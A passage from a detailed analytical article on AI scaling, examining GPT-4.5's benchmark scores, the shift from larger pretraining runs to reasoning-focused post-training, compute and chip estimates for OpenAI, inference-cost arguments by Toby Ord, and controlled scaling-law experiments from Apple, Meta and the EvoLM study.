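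Lockwood took the remarks about data as an admission that adding GPUs no longer improves quality in proportion, and called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". But the laws never predicted proportional improvement, and they include a separate penalty for limited data. The team itself concluded that researchers would now have to get models to learn more from the same text, through many improvements of 10 or 20 per cent each, as they had already done for compute efficiency.

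### The scores

OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini but not with GPT-4. None of the tests below existed when GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI did not run GPT-4 on them for the GPT-4.5 launch. The figures are percentages from the announcement. It gives the SimpleQA results without model names, so the names come from an article by Weights & Biases. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix reported problems in real software. The last column shows how many fewer errors GPT-4.5 made than GPT-4o.

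| Test | Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 | 39% |
| GPQA | Science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 38% |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 30% |
| MMMLU | Academic subjects | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 19% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Coding | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 | 11% |

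The gain in factual recall is what one would expect from a larger model. It is even clearer on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, where GPT-4o scored 28 per cent, o1 55 and GPT-4.5 78. OpenAI also advertised a lower hallucination rate on SimpleQA, down from 61.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 37.1, but this is hardly a separate gain. For both models, the accuracy and hallucination rates add up to almost exactly 100 per cent, so neither declined to answer very often, and GPT-4.5 hallucinated less mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

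GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o least in coding, which mattered commercially because coding was one of the main things customers paid for. Of the two coding tests, o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by 22 on SWE-Lancer.

Grok 3 probably used a similar amount of pretraining compute to GPT-4.5. According to each company's own figures, Grok 3 scored higher in mathematics (52.2 per cent to 36.7) but lower on SimpleQA (43.6 per cent to 62.5). This is another sign that mathematics scores depend heavily on the training recipe.

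### Which model to compare it with

Running the same test on GPT-4.5 and the original GPT-4 would overstate the benefit of the tenfold increase in compute, because OpenAI also improved its data, architecture and post-training between the two models. The original GPT-4 is still the obvious baseline, since both models come from one company and the ratio of their compute is roughly known.

Most users compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which they already had, rather than with GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), by May 2024 GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4, on English text and code. Chow blames these intermediate releases for much of the disappointment, because they had given users two years of improvements in small steps.

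GPT-4o is still a fair baseline, since GPT-4.5 should have had most of those improvements too. According to the system card, GPT-4.5 builds on GPT-4o and uses similar post-training methods, and GPT-4.5's training run probably began in the month GPT-4o came out. OpenAI's GPQA score for GPT-4o matches the one xAI attributed to the May 2024 release, so OpenAI was probably using the first version of GPT-4o. In that case GPT-4.5 benefited from nine more months of post-training research. If the methods really were similar, the reductions in the table are a fair measure of the effect of the extra scale. They are smaller than the 55 per cent reduction in errors on MMLU from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

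Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4o used, which weakens this comparison. Epoch AI estimates 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Combined with the range for GPT-4.5, this implies that GPT-4.5 used between 2.5 and 56 times as much. A 38 per cent cut in science errors would be excellent for 2.5 times the compute but poor for 56 times.

OpenAI may also have put less post-training work into GPT-4.5 than into its other products. Chen told Kantrowitz that the company had been "largely focused on developing the reasoning paradigm" in the years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 did get less post-training, its scores understate what the base model could have become. But OpenAI would have had a strong reason to do that work if it believed the base model was outstanding.

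GPT-4.5 looks worst when compared with o3-mini, at least in science and mathematics. It solved barely a third of the AIME problems, while o3-mini solved seven in eight at about a fiftieth of the price per token, by Chow's estimate. The gap in cost per answer is smaller, because o3-mini is a reasoning model and writes many more tokens. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so the comparison shows that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get right answers in mathematics, but it is not evidence that pretraining had stopped working. On factual recall, where thinking longer helps less, o3-mini scored only 15 per cent.

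### Chow's extrapolation from Llama 3

To avoid having to choose a baseline, Trevor Chow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute should raise benchmark scores. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Chow assumed that Meta's methods changed little in that time, so the models differed mainly in compute. For each benchmark, he fitted a curve relating compute to score. He estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much. He then extended the curves to that amount and compared the predicted scores with GPT-4.5's actual ones.

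He found that GPT-4.5 was "on track with, if not beating," the trend. The extrapolation is short, because 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is less than seven times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If the result is right, the gains from scale in GPT-4.5 were about as large as those between one Llama model and the next, which is evidence against the claim that benchmark gains were shrinking. The result doesn't directly show whether a scaling law for loss held.

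The assumption that the Llama models were equally efficient is only roughly true. Elsewhere in the post, Chow estimates that efficiency grows fourfold a year, which would make methods 2.5 times as efficient after eight months. Models in one family probably share more of their methods than that figure implies.

A second difference within the family helps his case. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 210 per parameter, while the largest model got about 39 per parameter. According to the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a run with the ideal balance of parameters and tokens could have matched the smaller model's loss with about 58 per cent of its compute, but would have needed 94 per cent for the larger one. So while compute rises sixfold from the smaller model to the larger, effective compute rises almost tenfold, which makes a curve fitted to raw compute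 too steep. If OpenAI kept closer to the ideal balance, Chow's predictions for GPT-4.5 would then be too high, and a model that met them would have done better than it seems. The smallest Llama models could instead make the curve too flat if Meta trained them partly on the output of larger ones, because they would then score too well for their compute.

Applying Meta's curve to OpenAI is riskier because the two companies' methods may differ in efficiency. If OpenAI's were twice as efficient, GPT-4.5 should have performed like a Llama model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a result on the curve would be slightly disappointing. Epoch AI's inputs also leave GPT-4.5's compute uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, or about a third of a tenfold step along the curve.

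Chow reports a second calculation that avoids part of this problem. It starts from GPT-4's actual scores and takes only the slope of the curve from Meta, so it doesn't matter whether the two companies start from the same level. But GPT-4.5 came two years later, so he has to use effective compute, which relies on his assumption of fourfold yearly growth. He says the results are very similar, but they depend on that rate, and published estimates of it differ widely. At twofold growth, the effective increase is 40 times instead of 160, and GPT-4.5 would easily beat the lower prediction. At tenfold growth, the increase is 1,000 times, and GPT-4.5 would probably fall short.

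Post-training is the most serious problem for both calculations. Chow compared finished products, and a company can raise its scores by training on material that resembles the tests. A reader commented under the post that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on these benchmarks, and that it is "very hard to know without access to the underlying base models." GPT-4.5 came out later than any of the Llama models in the fit, so better post-training could have raised its scores to the fitted curve even if its base model would have fallen below it. The problem is greatest for mathematics and smallest for factual recall, because post-training can't easily supply facts that the base model never learned.

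Chow's test is still better than judging by impressions from the launch, because its criterion for success is set in advance. Its result makes a sharp fall in benchmark gains unlikely, but the test can't detect a moderate one.

### Little gain for the price

Many users didn't care whether GPT-4.5 fit the scaling trend. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* called it "expensive, slow, and outdated". Altman described it as "a giant, expensive model", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). Chow thought OpenAI's launch video made matters worse by showing how small the improvements over GPT-4o were.

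OpenAI's tests with human judges support the complaint. In three categories of questions, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers over those of GPT-4o 56.8, 57.0 and 63.2 per cent of the time. (Chen gave Kantrowitz higher figures, of about 60 and almost 70 per cent.) In two of the categories, testers chose the much cheaper model more than four times in ten. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 solved about seven more problems out of every hundred than GPT-4o, but cost at least 15 times as much per token.

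In the recorded discussion, however, one team member said that people had liked GPT-4.5 "much more than we thought". Both accounts may be accurate, since the model's strengths were writing, conversation and general knowledge, and people who wanted these had less reason to look at coding scores.

The most worrying comparison for OpenAI was probably with Anthropic. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective. He did not attribute this to a document or a named employee, but it fits the public results. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model released the same week, beat GPT-4.5 in many areas.

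The Decoder suspected that training data were part of the reason. GPT-4.5's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and developers had since become much better at producing synthetic data. Such improvements are generally harder to adopt in very large runs. OpenAI had to settle most of GPT-4.5's recipe before a run that lasted months, while a company that trains smaller models can adopt a better method in its next run.

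## Why companies moved to smaller models with more post-training, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, at about the time GPT-4.5's training run probably ended, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that an early reasoning model placed in the 62nd percentile of human competitors on problems from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, while GPT-4o placed in the 11th. The reinforcement learning behind such models took little extra compute, so companies had less reason to pay for a larger pretraining run.

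### How much pretraining the new method replaced

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The analysts fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT models, then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute.

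They made the same estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its longest thinking setting, the gain on a mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

Reasoning training helped much less with some other tasks. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, which tests how well models can identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing either. These tasks were exceptions in Epoch AI's collection, where only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain. But benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those questions. The average gain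 across everything people use models for is therefore probably smaller than the average across benchmarks.

The tenfold figure is a rough central estimate for mathematics and science. It rests on few models, some uncertain pairings and a curve that the analysts extended beyond their data. It also includes the benefit of longer answers, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it.

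### $202 million against $22 million

Epoch AI converted the tenfold figure into dollars in its September 2025 article on GPT-5. Before reasoning models, companies typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For GPT-4.5, that would mean around $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a company could spend the same $2 million on post-training and reach similar overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a reduction by a factor of just over nine.

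These are round numbers for illustration. According to a footnote, the estimated saving is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. The calculations also leave out the experiments needed to develop the new methods, so the whole project may not have become any cheaper.

Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a reducible loss about 50 per cent higher. It would predict text less well and probably know fewer facts, as o3-mini's poor factual recall suggests, but it would make up for this on problems where careful reasoning helps.

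When a company decides where to spend more money, the return on the additional spending matters more than the total. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a company spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million. The company would choose to triple pretraining only if it believed very strongly in larger base models.

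The bargain shrinks as post-training grows. Take the $20 million base model and raise its post-training budget tenfold, twice:

| Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Cost of the latest tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | |
| $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | $18 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | $180 million |

By the last row, the company is spending more than it would have on the old recipe. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take them from the first row to the last in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, similarly wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

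This comparison is the best evidence that pretraining had become poor value for money in late 2024 and 2025, but it is not evidence that scaling laws failed. It contains no loss figures, and it measures the benefit of reasoning in units of pretraining compute, which makes sense only if more pretraining still raises scores. If pretraining had stopped helping altogether, no amount of it would have matched o1, and the saving could not be expressed as a finite number. The tenfold figure is also not evidence that pretraining still worked, because the analysts assumed that it did.

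### Why GPT-5 was not a bigger GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5 did. This estimate is an inference from outside the company, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Post-training's better returns explain why OpenAI would shift money towards it, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, a model it already had. Epoch AI argues that doing so would have taken too long. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a larger model needs more time and compute for each attempt. Researchers also have to test many versions of the training to find one that works, and designing good training tasks takes time. This work was still new in early 2025, and it was easier to learn on a smaller model.

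OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model or had a better reasoning model ready by the summer.

Serving costs are a less certain reason. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one. Nesov described a more specific obstacle in a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an essay about what a pretraining plateau would mean for AI forecasts. He worked out the ideal size of a mixture-of-experts model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that one-eighth of its parameters are active for each token and that it needs 120 training tokens per active parameter:

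6 × N × 120N = 5 × 10²⁶, so N ≈ 830 billion active parameters

That makes about 7 trillion parameters in total. At one byte each, they fill 7 terabytes of memory. The best widely available Nvidia server at the time had eight chips and 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the model would have needed at least five servers for every token. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so the delays between servers add up. Nvidia's newer racks have 13.7 terabytes, enough for the whole model, but they only began to come online in large numbers in mid-2025.

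Nesov thought GPT-5 might turn out to be a reasoning version of a model the size of GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5's compute, OpenAI chose a smaller model even though the hardware for the larger one was becoming available.

OpenAI did not cut its overall spending on compute when it made its final training run smaller. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $500 million, that would be a tenth of the 2024 total. Epoch AI found that final training runs also took a small share of research compute at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the money went to experiments, including those that made the new post-training methods work.

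It is also hard to say what should count as GPT-5's training compute. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

### Could OpenAI have done a 10²⁷ FLOP run?

If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have needed at least 10²⁷ FLOP, about 48 times GPT-4's compute. Transformer reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. For a full hundredfold increase over GPT-4, he started from the leaked 25,000 A100s and treated an H100 as three times as fast:

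25,000 × 100 ÷ 3 ≈ 830,000 chips

You rounded this to 800,000, more than OpenAI had.

A direct calculation gives similar results. An H100 working at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days:

10²⁷ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 325,000 chips

You's minimum of 200,000 chips would finish the job in just under five months, or faster with 8-bit numbers.

Later estimates of OpenAI's chips make the run look even harder in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical power to estimate that the company had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. One H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with an H100's top speed, normally for 8-bit operations (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The table shows how much of OpenAI's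 stock a 90-day run would have tied up, assuming 40 per cent utilisation throughout.

| Run | H100s needed | Share of stock, end of 2024 | Share of stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (midpoint for GPT-4.5) | 84,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, 8-bit | 162,000 | 42% | 9% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, 16-bit | 325,000 | 84% | 19% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP (100 times GPT-4) | 682,000 | 177% | 39% |

OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers. Transformer cites an estimate that answering users' requests took 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute. If so, about 216,000 of its 386,000 chips were free at the end of 2024, and a 16-bit training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied all of them for four and a half months, leaving none for experiments. In You's view, tying up half the company's chips for a single run would be "pretty irresponsible".

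The chips also had to be close together, because training across distant sites is less efficient. xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site big enough in 2025, but that changed quickly. By December, Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the time GPT-4's training run took, according to Lee's figures.

The supply of chips was growing too slowly to sustain the old pattern anyway. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, but OpenAI's stock of chips grew only about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025 combined, despite enormous spending. You thought a hundredfold step every three years might be feasible, and in October 2025 he did not expect a new 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run until 2027.

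A chip shortage is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a 10²⁷ FLOP model in the first half of 2025, but not for GPT-5 using less compute than GPT-4.5. Repeating GPT-4.5's training run would have taken about a fifth of OpenAI's chips at the start of 2025 and a much smaller share by December. OpenAI could have given GPT-5 at least that much compute but preferred to use the chips for something else. That choice supports the claim about value for money, but outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI's private loss curves were still improving as expected.

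### Ord on who pays for reasoning

The $202 million and $22 million figures cover only training. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reasoning models had shifted much of the cost to running the models, which companies pay for with every answer.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched off and on, and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. It also noted that the newer model wrote at least twice as much as the older one even with thinking off, so part of the apparent gain from training came from longer answers. Epoch AI treated this as a source of uncertainty, while Ord, using the same models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, included it in the calculation.

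He plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it generated. The newer model's scores lay close to a straight line when the token axis was logarithmic. He used that line to estimate what the newer model would have scored at the older model's output length. He attributed its gain over the older model at that length to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer output.

| Test | Total gain (points) | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
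|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ord's split depends on one pair of models and on a straight line that can't continue to 100 per cent, though he found that a curved line did not change the conclusion. The split also doesn't mean that reinforcement learning contributed little, because that training enabled the model to make use of the extra tokens. It does show that companies pay for the gains from longer answers each time they run the model.

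Long reasoning can make a model much more expensive to serve. In the illustration, the new methods save $180 million in training. OpenAI reportedly spent $1.8 billion on serving its models in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a 10 per cent rise in serving costs would cancel that saving within a year. A smaller model costs less per token, which offsets some of the cost of longer outputs, and users don't need long reasoning for every question. Still, a company that compares only training budgets will overstate the advantage of reasoning over a larger base model.

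Ord later made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning itself gains much less from added compute than longer thinking does. In a chart OpenAI had published of o1's scores on AIME, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Since Ord also believed that pretraining had "stalled out", he expected progress from adding compute to weaken considerably.

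Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of the gains come with longer answers but disputes both the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the cost will last. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and the chart had few points from which to estimate a slope. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, at a far smaller scale than o1, a newer form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI doubled the slope at full scale, Ord's 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold.

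The article compares two OpenAI models that both solved about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to do this, while in December GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million and cost a third as much overall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers many more benchmarks and finds that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At those rates, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in about a year and a half to two years.

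This only partly answers Ord. The price of a given level of performance falls quickly, but a company trying to lead has to pay for the newest level, and *The Price of Progress* itself notes that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models. Cheap models trained to imitate larger ones may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. If a model does a job that would take a person twice as long, and uses twice as many tokens, its cost relative to the person's wages stays the same. Rising costs per task are a bad sign only if they outpace the human cost of the same work. The article suggests that most progress in 2025 probably did not raise costs relative to human labor, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data and doesn't test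 it.

According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, even if nobody found a new way to scale, better algorithms would continue to multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by about 1.4, for a combined tenfold increase every 1.6 years. Ord made his own forecast more specific in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, where he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run of that size.

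Ord assumes the pretraining slowdown rather than testing it, but his analysis gives a reason to expect the trade-off to shift back toward pretraining. If each further gain from reasoning makes every answer more expensive, a better base model that needs fewer tokens becomes more valuable.

### Erdil's forecast for the end of 2025

In an early-2025 essay for Epoch AI on the lull after GPT-4, Erdil expected the leading companies to release models that year trained on around 100,000 H100s, typically with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and perhaps a hundred times more reinforcement learning than before.

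As in his argument about waiting for better algorithms, he counted a tenfold increase in compute as about 17 months of algorithmic progress. He added the ten months left in the year and expected models to make the equivalent of 27 months of progress by the end of it, more than they had made since GPT-4. His median predictions for the best scores at the end of 2025 were 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and around 75 per cent on FrontierMath.

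Both forecasts were too high. By the end of December, the best scores companies had reported were a little over 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and about 40 per cent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The best models failed about twice as many of the software tasks as he expected, and more than twice as many of the mathematics problems.

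Erdil had assumed models with about 14 times GPT-4's compute, but most of them never came out. Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were probably about that size, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reasoning training, and xAI, which made the Grok models, may have been less efficient than its rivals. Most of the other leading models up to September 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI.

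Without the increase in compute, Erdil's own conversion leaves 10 of the 27 months. His reasoning would then predict lower scores, so the missed forecast is not evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models. It doesn't confirm his view of scaling either. Reinforcement learning grew a lot that year, and his conversion relied on a high estimate of algorithmic progress, so nobody can tell how the larger models would have scored. A correct forecast would have been more informative, because it would have meant that companies could reach those scores without the pretraining he thought they needed.

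Erdil misjudged what companies would do, perhaps because he underestimated how much the new models would cost. He expected them to launch at two or three times their predecessors' price per token, but OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's. At two or three times the price, a model with GPT-4.5's strengths might have found many more buyers.

AI progress appears to have sped up despite the missed forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its composite index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Most leading models during that time used only modestly more training compute than GPT-4, so the faster progress is little evidence either way about the returns to pretraining.

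## Experiments that vary compute and hold the rest fixed

Commercial releases differ in compute, data and post-training all at once, but researchers can isolate the effect of compute by training many smaller models with the same recipe and testing the base models directly. These experiments are limited by their size, since even the largest run described here used less than a five-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

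### Benchmark scores under one recipe

In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 experiments with one architecture and the same mix of text, which was 75 per cent web pages, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics. In the main series, they kept to 20 tokens per parameter, so model and data grew together. The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and trained on 357 billion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. They tested the base models on 12 benchmarks, including school science, trivia, arithmetic problems and programming.

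A simple formula described the results:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted on multiple-choice tests for the score expected from guessing. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On a given benchmark, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks −log Q by the same proportion. Suppose it halves each time, which is equivalent to taking the square root of Q. A model that starts at 10 per cent then goes to 32, 56, 75, 87 and 93 per cent. The gains rise from 22 points to 25, then shrink to 19, 12 and 6 as the scores approach 100 per cent.

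The team then fitted the formula only to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the larger ones, which used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. This is good evidence that benchmark gains need not shrink faster than the curve implies when the training recipe stays the same. But the test covered only dense base models and a short extrapolation.

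Krajewski and colleagues also trained models on C4, an older collection of web text. In runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, general-knowledge scores still rose with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The choice of text caused this, but a developer who looked only at the coding tests would have concluded that scaling had failed. Bloomberg's sources had partly blamed a lack of code for Orion's weakness at programming.

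### Meta's forecast for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta extrapolated much further in 2024, when it forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on school science questions. The model had 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small runs used for the forecast, which was only slightly too low. Meta used the small runs to relate compute to the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, then converted this probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

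This is the best historical test of whether benchmark scores kept rising as expected, because Meta disclosed the model's training compute and it was nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. The result is evidence against a sharp drop in benchmark gains up to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The test was also easier than the factor of 3,800 suggests. For the second step, Meta used its older Llama 2 models as well as the small runs. The largest Llama 2 model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so Meta extrapolated the accuracy curve only about fiftyfold. School science questions are also easy for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which puts its accuracy near the top of an S-shaped curve, where a forecast can't be far off.

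When the Apple team tried the two-step method on its own models, the average error was about three times that of the direct formula, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models very well but still predicted the larger ones badly. Meta's success over such a long extrapolation may therefore be partly due to the Llama 2 models, or to luck.

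OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI extrapolated from smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, across a thousandfold difference in compute. It noted that performance on a single problem could get worse with scale even as the average improved smoothly.

### More text for a model of the same size

One controlled study did find a plateau. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens of filtered web text. The largest run took about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/2,700 of GPT-4's compute. On six tests of common sense and basic science, the average score of the one-billion-parameter model rose from about 46 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 52 per cent at 80 billion. Doubling the text to 160 billion tokens added less than a percentage point. The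 researchers estimated that performance saturates at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

They also post-trained the models on mathematics. After instruction tuning, the small model's score on mathematics problems (taking its most common answer out of 16) rose from 8 per cent at 20 billion pretraining tokens to 15 per cent at 80 billion, but only to 17 per cent at 320 billion. On some tests outside mathematics, scores fell once pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

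All these gains come from training a model of fixed size on more text. In the Chinchilla formula, more text shrinks the data penalty but does not change the size penalty. The table applies the re-fitted formula to some of the study's settings.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.713 |
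| 1 billion | 80 billion | 80 | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.571 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 160 | 0.357 | 0.166 | 0.523 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 320 | 0.357 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.435 |

The last two rows use the same compute, 16 times as much as the first. Increasing model size and text together cuts the reducible loss by 39 per cent. Adding only text cuts it by 32 per cent and cannot remove the part of the loss due to the model's size. The scaling law therefore predicts that a small model will saturate, although the scores flattened somewhat more sharply than the predicted losses.

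The study's comparison at equal compute fits the formula less well. After reinforcement learning, the small model trained on 320 billion tokens solved 25 per cent of the mathematics problems, while the larger model trained on 80 billion solved 20 per cent. When both were trained on 160 billion tokens, the larger model solved 34.8 per cent and the small one 22.5 per cent. Qi and colleagues conclude that a larger model does better after post-training only if it has been trained on enough text. They may be right, but the larger model's score rose by 15 points when its training text doubled, and with so few models, part of that jump could be chance.

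Apple's experiments suggest that the benefit of extra text shrinks gradually, with no abrupt change at 160 tokens per parameter. The team trained models at five ratios, up to 160, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to benchmark accuracy. They left the runs with the highest ratio and those with the most compute out of the fit, then used the formula to predict both groups' accuracy to within two points on average. The threshold in EvoLM therefore seems to be more the point where the gains became small than a limit.

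The largest models of the period stayed well below that threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and GPT-4 on about 46 per active parameter, according to leaked figures. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size, but its price suggests a much larger model than GPT-4o, so the saturation reported in EvoLM is unlikely to explain GPT-4.5's reception.

### The best score that a given amount of pretraining allows

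Nobody outside the companies can repeat these experiments with the post-training that commercial models receive. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested over 2,000 more. Most were versions of open-weight models that other people had post-trained. The researchers estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. This score is a rough measure of how well a base model with that much pretraining compute can perform after good post-training.

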